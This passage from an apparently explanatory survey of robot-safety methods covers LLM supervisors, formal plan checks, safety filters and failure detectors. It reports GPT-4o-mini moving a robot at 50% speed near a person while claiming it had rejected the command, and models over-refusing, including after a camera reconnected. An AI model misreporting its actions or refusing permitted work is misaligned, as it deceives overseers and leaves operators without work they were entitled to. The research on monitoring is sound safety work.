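| Model | Full history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

These are small or older models, so the counts are weak evidence about today's best planners. The kinds of mistake are more informative. After a camera had reconnected, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands for up to eight turns because it still treated the camera as disconnected. Shortening the history fixed this but nearly doubled the model's violations. Bajrami and colleagues suggest that violations rose because the shorter history left out the early turns in which the model had been checking every sensor.

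In another session, a person stood 0.6 m away and the operator requested 50% speed. GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at 50% but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the command. Auditors should therefore rely on a supervisor's tool-call record, because its own account can be false.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were overly cautious far more often than they committed violations. In each session, the models had 17 chances to slow the robot to 30% instead of stopping it. With the full history, Gemini slowed it an average of 1.8 times and mostly refused to let it move at all. A larger Qwen model had no violations in a simulated version of the test, but it refused 62% of commands outright.

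Gemini had zero violations in 500 commands when given the full history, but this doesn't prove that it was safe. Even if the commands were independent, the true violation rate could be as high as about one in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Delay and smaller models

A person walking at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 m per second crosses the half-meter between the slow zone and the stop zone in 0.36 seconds. With the full history, the three cloud models took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command. In 4.4 seconds, the person could walk about 6 m, so they could bump into the robot before such a planner had slowed it.

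Qwen3 8B, which ran on a local graphics card, was much faster, with a median of 1.26 seconds, but it committed by far the most violations. Jindal and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ASIMOV-2.0, where GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were 20% and 5% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming risks. Size is an imperfect guide, since GPT-5 nano is the smallest of the three but wasn't the least accurate. Letting small models reason for longer reduced their violations of physical limits, but it also took more time. The shorter reasoning of the model trained on 200 examples therefore helps with safety as well as cost.

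Hansen and Xu designed ER 2 to reduce the delay by planning the next step while the robot moves, and they report delays of under a second. This is a large improvement for noticing a spill or deciding to retry a grasp, but a person can still walk more than a meter in 0.8 seconds.

The network connection is another weak point. Google offers a VLA that runs on the robot, while developers reach ER 2 over the internet. If the connection drops, the VLA could continue its last command unsupervised. A simple program on the robot can prevent this by stopping the arm if it receives no signal from the supervisor for too long.

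The same kind of program helps when the supervisor responds without making a decision. In one early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues therefore limited later runs to 20 tool calls per turn. They recommend that ordinary code enforce every fixed distance and speed limit, and that language models handle only decisions that can wait several seconds. On industrial robots, certified stop functions enforce such limits.

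### Turning general rules into constraints on a plan

For slower decisions, developers can also use ordinary code to check the planner's output. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces RoboGuard, which combines a language model with a formal check of the plan. The design has three stages:

1. Developers write general rules, such as not harming people.
2. A separate "root-of-trust" language model combines the rules with a description of the current scene. It writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.
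3. A control synthesis program checks the planner's proposal against these constraints and works out a sequence of actions that satisfies them.

For example, a user might ask for tea while a child is sitting at the table. The root-of-trust model could write

G ¬carry(kettle, table)

¬pour(kettle) U inspect(mug)

Here G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must never carry the kettle to the table, and must not pour before inspecting the mug. A plan to carry the kettle to the table and pour there breaks both constraints. A plan to take the kettle to the counter, inspect the mug and then pour satisfies them.

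Once the constraints exist, the check is exact and gives the same answer every time. Users cannot change what G means through persuasion. A person can also see which constraint a plan broke, as with a constitution.

The remaining weakness is in translating rules into constraints. If the scene description leaves out the child, the model lacks the information it needs to write the rule about the table, and the program will approve a dangerous plan because the plan breaks none of the constraints. The constraints also apply only to named actions, so they can forbid carrying the kettle to the table but don't limit how far the VLA tilts it on the way to the counter.

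### When the supervisor shares the planner's errors

Using one model to both plan and supervise is convenient, but a mistake about the scene then affects both jobs. If the model mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one and plans to put it in the microwave, it will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the plan. A separate copy of the model has the same problem, because it was trained on the same data and receives the same image.

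A supervisor that shares the planner's errors can approve many more unsafe plans. If a supervisor usually misses 10% of dangers and its mistakes are independent of the planner's, it will approve about 10 of 100 unsafe plans. But if 50 of those plans are unsafe because the planner misread the image, and the supervisor misreads it in the same way, it will approve all 50 and about 5 of the others, for a total of about 55.

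Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Layering them helps only if they miss different hazards. To make shared mistakes less likely, a developer can use a supervisor from another company, give it a different camera view or add a depth sensor. Because the sensor measures distance directly, it can detect a person whom both the supervisor and the model it oversees have mistaken for a coat.

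Huang's LEASH, which reviews tasks and actions at separate gates, shows that the choice of planner matters even with a separate reviewer. The gate that checks each action let through 25 to 33 unsafe actions when the planner was GPT-6 Luna, and 13 when it was Gemini 4 Argon, which had good spatial understanding but sometimes ignored the safety policy. Some of this difference may reflect how many unsafe actions each planner proposed.

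Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a supervisor. Developers can instead collect scenes in which their own planner makes dangerous mistakes, test each candidate supervisor on those scenes, and count how many of the mistakes it catches.

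## Safety filters between the policy and the motors

A safety filter is a small calculation that runs at every control step, often 20 times a second, after the VLA proposes a movement and before the motors receive it. The filter changes the proposal only as much as needed to keep the robot within a defined safe set. Because it is small and runs at every step, it can act quickly enough to stop an arm from knocking over a glass on its way to the cup, whereas a planner that needs a second to respond is too slow. It also works in the middle of a chunk, when the VLA can't react.

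Unlike SafeVLA's limit on average harm, a filter's limit applies at every step, and the policy itself stays as it is.

### The nearest safe action

To define the safe set, engineers write a function h of the robot's state x, chosen so that h(x) ≥ 0 whenever the robot is safe. For a robot's hand near a glass, h could be the distance between them minus a safety margin. The most common kind of filter uses h as a control barrier function. At each step, it finds the command u that solves

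minimize ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_VLA is the velocity the VLA proposed, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The constraint limits how fast h can shrink, and the limit is proportional to h.

Suppose the hand is 0.15 m from the glass, the margin is 0.10 m and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.05 m and may shrink by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m per second. If the VLA commands the hand to move straight at the glass at 0.25 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.10 m/s. An additional sideways movement of 0.20 m/s would stay the same because it doesn't bring the hand closer.

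The speed limit falls as the hand approaches the glass, so the hand slows down smoothly and never crosses the margin. At 0.02 m from the margin, it may approach at only 0.04 m/s. A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 10, the hand could keep its full 0.25 m/s until it was 12.5 cm from the glass.

An obstacle's motion counts towards the limit on how fast h may shrink. If somebody slides the glass towards the hand at 0.15 m/s, h is already shrinking faster than the 0.10 m/s limit, so the filter has to move the hand away at 0.05 m/s.

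### Telling the filter what to avoid

The formula needs the position and shape of the glass, which the VLA doesn't supply. The filter also needs to distinguish obstacles from the object the robot is supposed to pick up, or it will keep the hand away from both.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) gets this information from separate models. At the start of a run, its system, AEGIS, gives a VLM the command and a camera image, and the VLM names the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". An object detector finds the obstacle in the image, and depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. The filter calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds.

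To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues made SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target or in the arm's path. Across 1,600 runs, π0.5 collided 82.9% of the time without the filter and 31.1% with it. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked fewer obstacles over in front of the objects it needed. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

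AEGIS identifies and measures the obstacle only once, because a VLM is too slow to query at every step. If the obstacle moves, the filter keeps avoiding the old position. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the VLM by using attention inside the policy. It identifies an attention head in π0.5 (one of many small units that weigh parts of the input) that focuses on the object the arm is about to approach. The filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly receives the most attention, it treats the whole scene as obstacles. A fast segmentation model updates the objects' positions at every step.

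Park and colleagues compared this filter with one that fixes the obstacle's position at the start, using exact data from the simulator. The table shows their results averaged over the four SafeLIBERO suites.

| Obstacle | Filter | Collided | Completed task | Completed task without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
| Still | Fixed at start | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
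| Still | Attention-guided | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Fixed at start | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Moving | Attention-guided | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was barely better than no filter, while the attention-guided filter did about as well as it did with still obstacles. Reading the attention took 0.8 milliseconds. On a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, the whole filter took 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, mostly for perception.

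The filter's weakness is that it takes its target from the policy it is meant to check. If a user asks for a spoon and a scene prior sends the arm towards a knife, the filter will probably classify the knife as the target and let the arm reach it. The attention signal may also be weakest when the policy is failing. In 80 runs on long tasks, early attention to the correct object was stronger in runs that later succeeded, and the filter also did worst on those tasks.

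### Guarding more of the arm

AEGIS and the attention-guided filter protect only the space around the gripper, so a robot reaching for a dish can still sweep a glass off the table with its forearm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same calculation. To follow a moving hazard, the system tracks points on it from one camera image to the next and shifts the hazard's original ellipsoid to match.

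Agarwal tested the filter on π0.5 with six kinds of hazard motion, including a stationary hazard, a small circular orbit and a 300 mm slide.

| Filter | Collided | Completed task | Completed task without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

A run counts as a collision if the hazard moves more than about a millimeter, so many of these collisions are light. The robot itself touched the hazard in 53.85% of runs without a filter and 13.17% with the five ellipsoids. On a small physical arm, runs with contact fell from 11 of 16 to 3, but completed tasks also fell, from 13 to 11.

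Agarwal also reran AEGIS on the original SafeLIBERO tasks. The robot collided in 30.75% of runs, close to the 31.1% that Hu and colleagues reported, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. On the same tasks, covering the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate from 31.31% to 25.19%. The success rate fell by four percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

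*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports the best avoidance rate on SafeLIBERO. Its filter maps all the occupied space around the robot with depth sensors, so it doesn't depend on a VLM naming the right obstacle. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function h that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. The filter covers the whole arm and anything it is holding, since a long spoon can hit things the gripper would miss. It raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks than π0.5 alone. The filter ran in real time on a physical arm while people interfered and obstacles moved.

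Another option is to apply the constraint while the VLA is generating the movement. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies it during the passes that turn noise into a movement. It reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success on SafeLIBERO.

### Harms without a simple distance

Nobody can easily write a formula for how close an open bag of candy is to spilling, because that depends on how the bag folds, where the candy sits and how fast the robot lifts it. A rule that kept the robot a minimum distance from the bag would be too strict, because the robot has to touch the bag.

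Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the formula with three learned parts:

1. A world model compresses the camera images into a vector z, the latent state, and predicts the next one, z′, for any action. For the candy bag, it learned from 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of random movements and 300 of a person lifting the bag, half of them with spills.
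2. A classifier, ℓ(z), learns from images that people have labeled. It is negative if candy has spilled and positive otherwise.
3. A value function, V(z), estimates whether the robot can still avoid a spill.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Suppose ℓ is 1 while the candy is in the bag and −1 after a spill. If the robot has pulled the bag up so sharply that every possible action ends in a spill, V(z′) is −1 for all of them, so V(z) is also −1, although the image still looks fine. If lowering the bag would save the candy, V(z) is 1. In a simulated test with two blocks that must not fall over, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

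When the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value is too low, a learned safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a policy trained to lift the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed during the demonstrations so that nothing fell out, but with the bag unsealed, the policy often spilled most of the candy. Over 15 runs, the filter reduced the number with a spill by 63.6%, and all but one of the remaining spills involved less than 5% of the bag's contents. It also left a good policy's performance unchanged.

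### The smoothness problem

Switching to a safety policy can prevent the spill, but it can also keep the robot from completing the task, because the safety policy's objective doesn't include lifting the bag. A control barrier filter would instead find the safe action closest to the one originally proposed. To compare actions, it needs a value that falls gradually as they become riskier.

A classifier's output stays near its maximum until the spill and then drops sharply, so nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the maximum steepness of the value function is at most a fixed multiple of the classifier's. A smooth classifier is then enough to give a smooth value function. The proof doesn't show that a steep classifier always causes trouble,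 but the paper's experiments support that claim.

The remedy, LatentCBF, makes two changes to training. First, a penalty keeps the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples close to a chosen value, which requires no extra labels. Second, the value function learns from a mixture of the safety policy's actions and the original policy's. Otherwise, the training data would contain mostly cautious actions, and the value function would be inaccurate for the actions the filter later has to check. At run time, the filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one closest to the action the original policy proposed.

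LatentCBF was tested on a candy-lifting policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, with 60 runs per filter. Without a filter, the robot spilled candy in 62% of runs and lifted the bag safely in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of runs, so success stayed at 38%. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. Removing only the slope penalty returned success to 38%, which is strong evidence that smoothness caused the improvement on this task.

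### Constraints stated in words

Each of these learned filters enforces one fixed constraint, and a household would need many. Adding "avoid the wine bottle" to a VLA's command may not work, because such constraints can have little effect on its movements, as Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They trained a single value function that receives the constraint as text, along with the camera images and the robot's joint positions, through π0.5's backbone. The same scene can therefore have different values under different constraints.

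The filter reduced violations but made the robot much worse at its tasks. When a simulated robot had to put a block in a goal area without touching one or two named objects, collisions fell from 76% to 46% and success fell from 100% to 40%. When it had to wipe a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to 6%.

Stacking three blocks in a stated order went better. The unfiltered controller never succeeded because it always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers had made sure that was the wrong one. With the filter, the robot took the blocks in the right order in 80% of runs and finished the stack in 52%.

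The filter did respond to the wording of the constraint. In a separate version of the block-placing test, the robot touched the named object in 26% of runs and an unmentioned object in 74%. For objects absent from the filter's training, the rates were much closer, at 52% and 60%. Users therefore can't count on the filter to protect an object it wasn't trained on, even if they name it.

Tabbara and colleagues used the simulator to label violations during training, because VLMs missed too many. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate of the eleven VLMs they tested, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe images but caught only 56.4% of the violations.

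### What the guarantee requires

A control barrier filter mathematically guarantees that h never becomes negative, provided h starts at zero or above and the constraint holds at every moment. Yet robots using the filters above collided in roughly 9–31% of SafeLIBERO runs. The guarantee requires correct information about the scene, the robot's motion and the harm, and an error in any of these can cause an accident.

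**Perception.** Hu and colleagues assume in their theorem that the VLM names the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. They attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception errors. In the glass example, if the cameras place the glass 5 cm too far away, the hand can come within 5 cm of it instead of 10. An error of more than 10 cm could let the hand hit the glass even though the filter works as designed. In Agarwal's tests, the position error was typically about 2 cm for a still hazard and was about 5 cm when tracking a moving one. Naming errors can be worse because they can make the filter guard the wrong object, as the VLM's description did in 6 of 624 runs.

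**Dynamics.** The filter also assumes that the arm moves as commanded. Many VLAs command only the gripper's motion, and a separate controller computes the joint movements, so the elbow may swing somewhere the filter didn't predict. People can also move between checks. At 20 checks a second, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm before the next check. In one simulated condition, Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, and the arm still collided in 18.43% of runs, compared with 22.44% when the filter relied on cameras. Better perception alone would not have prevented most of those collisions.

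A filter prevents only the harm that h describes, so one based on distance to obstacles wouldn't keep the phone off the hot stove. A latent filter learns its constraint from data, so its assurance covers only situations that its world model represents correctly. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter classified positions as unrecoverable if a right turn was the only escape. That error was cautious, but a world model trained without examples of bags tearing could lead the filter to allow unsafe actions. Neither version of their latent filter has a formal guarantee for the real robot.

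Sometimes no available command satisfies the constraint, for example when an obstacle closes in on an arm that has no room to retreat. Park and colleagues' filter then stops the robot, which may not prevent a collision if the obstacle keeps moving. Agarwal's filter executes the VLA's original command and logs it, so the robot is unprotected when it may need protection most. Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. A robot that works near people would still need the certified stop functions that safety standards cover.

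### When a correction confuses the policy

A filter can keep the robot safe but make the task fail. Suppose that in every demonstration the arm moves a sponge straight across the table to a basket. If a bottle blocks the way, the filter may push the arm high above it, where the camera view and joint positions are unlike any in the training data. The VLA must continue from there and may move erratically. Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.50% without a filter to 21.94% with a filter covering the wrist and forearm.

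A safety filter can also leave the arm stuck. As *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out, the safe action closest to the VLA's proposal may hold the arm at the obstacle's edge instead of moving it around. The paper's method keeps the safety constraint but adds a preference for actions that follow a route past the obstacle and back to the task.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead. Its method, InteR-VLA, starts with 50 demonstrations of the usual path and adds 150 that complete the task in other ways. In the "diverse" version, the demonstrators take curved paths or paths shifted left or right, with no obstacle present. In the "multimodal" version, they go over or around an obstacle that blocks the usual path. For comparison, another policy gets 150 more demonstrations of the usual path.

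They tested all three on a real arm, using the filter from AEGIS and an obstacle that always blocked the direct route. The table shows the share of 20 runs that completed the task without a collision.

| Added demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual path | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual path | Yes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
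| Diverse | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multimodal | Yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 runs that used it. This was a much better record than AEGIS had in SafeLIBERO, but the scenes were simpler, with two tasks and a single blocking obstacle. However, the filter made π0.5 nearly useless when the policy was trained only on the usual demonstrations. The policy put the sponge in the basket in 30% of runs without the filter, hitting the obstacle each time, and in only 5% with it.

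Huang and colleagues also explain mathematically why variety should help. If the added demonstrations visit states closer to those the filter produces than the usual demonstrations do, mixing them in brings the whole dataset closer. For example, if the usual demonstrations are at a distance of 0.9 from the filtered states and the new ones are at 0.5, a mixture with three quarters new data is at most 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 away. The argument doesn't establish which demonstrations are closer to the filtered states, and developers can't check in advance because they don't yet know where the filter will push the robot.

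In experiments with a fixed amount of data, success on the sponge task rose as demonstrators used more ways around the obstacle. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs after training on ordinary drawer demonstrations and sponge demonstrations that used several ways around the obstacle, compared with 5% when all the demonstrations were ordinary. Both versions of InteR-VLA succeeded safely in at least 55% of runs when the sponge task had two obstacles or the drawer task had an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one. Policies trained on the usual path succeeded in 0% and 5% of runs, respectively.

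The filter is still needed when demonstrations are varied. When Huang and colleagues turned it off in the sponge task, the policy trained on diverse demonstrations avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacle setups and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The multimodal version, which had learned from demonstrations of going around obstacles, avoided collisions in only 65% and 35%.

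## Detecting a failing run and calling a person

A safety filter can keep the arm from hitting a glass, but it can't detect that the gripper has closed without grasping anything, that the robot is holding the wrong cup or that it has been tugging at the same drawer for a minute. A failure detector checks for such problems during the rollout and raises an alarm so that the robot can pause, try again or call a person. The alarm has to come early enough to be useful, but it must not go off during good runs. These aims conflict because a lower alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but also more false ones.

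### Scoring a run from inside the policy

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, look for the warning inside the VLA. When they plotted a VLA's internal vectors on ten long LIBERO tasks, the vectors from failing runs gathered in one region, whatever the task. In one run, the vectors entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. Their detector, SAFE, uses this pattern:

1. Each time the policy produces a chunk, SAFE takes the vectors from the policy's last layer, just before they become a movement, and combines them into a single vector, e.
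2. A small network, g, turns e into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total, s = Σ g(e).
3. In training, people mark each whole run as a success or a failure. The network learns to give high numbers throughout failed runs and low ones throughout successful runs, so nobody has to label the moment when things went wrong.
4. For every moment in a run, developers set a threshold equal to the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that only a chosen share of successful runs, α, should ever cross the threshold.
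5. If the score crosses the threshold, SAFE raises the alarm.

Suppose successful runs add 0.1 to the score per chunk on average and the margin is 1.5. After 12 chunks, a normal run has a score of 1.2 and the threshold is 2.7. If the robot then misses its grasp and each later chunk adds 0.8, the score first exceeds the threshold after chunk 15, when the score is 3.6 and the threshold is 3.0. The alarm therefore comes three chunks after the mistake.

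Gu and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, this version of SAFE averaged 81% on the tasks it was trained on and 78% on unseen tasks. On 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, it scored 87% on trained tasks and 64% on unseen ones. The real failures were more varied, and their vectors did not separate clearly from those of successful runs.

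SAFE also exceeded its false-alarm limit α for unseen tasks on three of five benchmarks, because the calibration runs came from other tasks.

SAFE often raised the alarm before a human annotator would have stepped in. With one VLA on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after just one timestep. The robot had barely moved by then, so SAFE was probably detecting a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake.

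### How early the alarms come

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. The table shows the share of failures each detector had caught by a given point in the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. "SAFE with memory" uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Robometer is the VLM-based reward model that rewarded the wrong drawer in training.

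| Detector | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Even the best detector missed nearly two thirds of the failures in the first half of the run. Some of those runs had probably not gone wrong yet, but a user who relies on the detector to prevent a spill would still get many late alarms.

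Bhardwaj and colleagues' own method, the progress probe, estimates from the VLA's internal vectors what fraction of the task remains, and compares this with the fraction expected to remain at that time. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the run is behind by 30 percentage points. The detector raises the alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

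Unlike SAFE, the probe needs no recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. It runs in about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer. On a real robot arm, it scored 0.81 at telling failing moments from successful ones on tasks it wasn't trained on, while SAFE scored 0.60. That test had only 20 runs per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A newer detector, MIND, also tries to explain the alarm. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break the policy's vectors into thousands of features and name those that reliably accompany a recognizable state or decision, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" turns on while "gripper near bowl" stays off, MIND can report that the policy's decision to close the gripper came too early.

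With π0.5 on four simulated tasks, MIND caught 99% of failures, typically within 10 control steps (the median), and wrongly flagged 3% of good runs. These were familiar tasks with new starting positions, so they were an easier test than SAFE's unseen tasks. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. MIND's explanations were much less reliable, naming the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA runs.

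All these detectors depend on the policy's own view of the scene. If the user asks for a different cup, a VLA with a strong scene prior might still fetch the usual one, smoothly and on schedule. A progress probe trained only on successes would probably not flag the error.

### Watching the movements

Other detectors use only the policy's output. A VLA often predicts a longer chunk of movements than the robot executes before the next prediction, so consecutive chunks overlap. If one chunk has the gripper moving left at a given moment and the next has it moving right at that same moment, the plan has changed. Occasional changes are normal, but repeated ones suggest that the run is failing.

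*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) feeds a small network two numbers per chunk: the disagreement with the previous chunk and the overall size of the commanded movements. Oversized corrections often come before a failure. Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe averaged 73.8% on unseen tasks across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 64.8% for SAFE. It works without access to the policy's internal vectors, so developers can also use it with a closed model.

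Action consistency misses failures in which the robot moves confidently. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with a measure of how far the policy's internal vectors are from those in its training data. With π0.5 on a real block task, consistency alone scored 0.95 and the internal measure 0.73, where a higher score means catching more failures with fewer false alarms. On a drawer task, consistency scored 0.62 and the internal measure 0.69. Raising the alarm when either measure crossed its threshold scored 0.81 on the block task and 0.68 on the drawer task, a compromise that makes sense when developers don't know which failures to expect. But a robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong cup in a familiar kitchen could still pass both checks.

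### Checking each subgoal with a VLM

A VLM can detect that a robot has picked the wrong cup because it compares the image with the command. In *VoLo*, Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) built VoLoAgent. Its planner is a VLM that checks a camera image every five seconds while the VLA works on one step, or subgoal, of the task. At each check, the planner lets the VLA continue, marks the subgoal as complete or pauses the arm to recover. To recover, it can write a new plan, give the VLA a different instruction or call a separate program for grasping or placing.

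π0.5 alone succeeded in 12.6% of runs on 126 simulated tasks. Adding a VLM to plan, monitor and give the VLA new instructions raised this to 35.0%, and adding the grasping and placing programs raised it to 41.8%. This first step therefore accounts for about 77% of the total gain. The monitor's own share is unknown because the comparison has no version that plans without monitoring.

The failure records suggest that recovery was important, but the evidence is rough. In a sample of 90 runs per system, VoLoAgent finished 58 with no unresolved failure, such as a wrong object or a stuck arm, and π0.5 finished 15 that way. Of the 43 additional runs, 27 had recovered from a failure and 16 had never had one. Recovery depends on the planner and the tools as well as the monitor, and π0.5 sometimes recovered by itself.

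Replacing the VLM gives further evidence. The table shows errors in 90 runs, and success over the full benchmark.

| VLM | Wrong judgments of completion | Missed failures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 2 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 184 | 44 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 176 | 81 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 359 | 89 | 20.0% |

All four models made few planning errors, at most nine each, so much of the difference in success probably comes from monitoring. A weaker VLM may also write less helpful instructions. The effect of monitoring would be simple to test directly, because *VoLo*'s software lets developers switch the source of the failure signal.

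Wrongly judging a subgoal done is especially harmful because the robot then starts the next one too early. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) reduces this risk by querying the VLM only when the arm and gripper positions suggest that something has happened, such as a grasp or a release.

VLM checks are also slow. Each call in VoLoAgent takes about one to five seconds, so a slip just after one check could go unnoticed for up to ten seconds. That delay is acceptable when a robot is stuck at a drawer but far too long when a glass is tilting. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides the checks the same way, using a fast consistency check for erratic movement and a VLM for lack of progress. Its VLM was GPT-4o, now an old model, which took 14 seconds on average.

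*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that frequent VLM calls leave the robot waiting, and recommends calling the VLM only after ordinary code detects a stall or failure. The design in *Body and Soul* (2026) counts progress when the robot gets at least 2 cm closer to its target than before, or when the VLM confirms that a phase is complete. After too long without progress, the VLM reviews the goal and may write a more specific instruction while the VLA keeps moving the arm. Moving during the review saves time when the alarm is false, but pausing is safer when the robot is holding a knife.

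### How many alarms are right

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the runs fail. A useful policy fails much less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of good runs. In 1,000 runs, there are 20 failures and 980 successes:

- true alarms: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- share of alarms that are right: 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

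If half the runs failed, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms are false, even though the detector is no worse.

If an operator were responsible for 20 robots that each complete 30 runs an hour, 12 runs would fail each hour, but the operator would get about 40 alarms, or one every 90 seconds. An operator who finds nothing wrong in nearly three quarters of them may start dismissing alarms without looking.

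Catching more failures would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct, which would be only 29% even if the detector caught all 20. Reducing false alarms to 1% of good runs instead would raise the share to 65%. A VLM could also review each alarm before it reaches a person. If the VLM dismissed 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones, about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 62% would be correct. The review would add a few seconds of delay and lead to two more missed failures per 1,000 runs.

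### How a person takes over

The robot first needs a safe way to wait for a person. A fixed arm can usually hold still, unless it is pouring. A balancing humanoid may fall if its motors simply stop, and Chen, Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that their method of pausing doesn't suit such robots. The person can cancel the task, give a new instruction or steer the robot past the difficulty. Developers can train the policy on the steered movements, as Amin and colleagues did with π∗0.6.

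In the laboratory, Ahmed and colleagues' operators stopped failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong. But these operators were watching one robot, and a remote operator who receives an alarm must also connect, look around and work out what the robot was doing.

Home robots already depend on remote operators. One example is NEO, a humanoid from 1X that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that operators would control NEO at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously, and that this remote control raised doubts about privacy. By October, NEO was on sale and an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* in the Russian magazine Computerra (2026).

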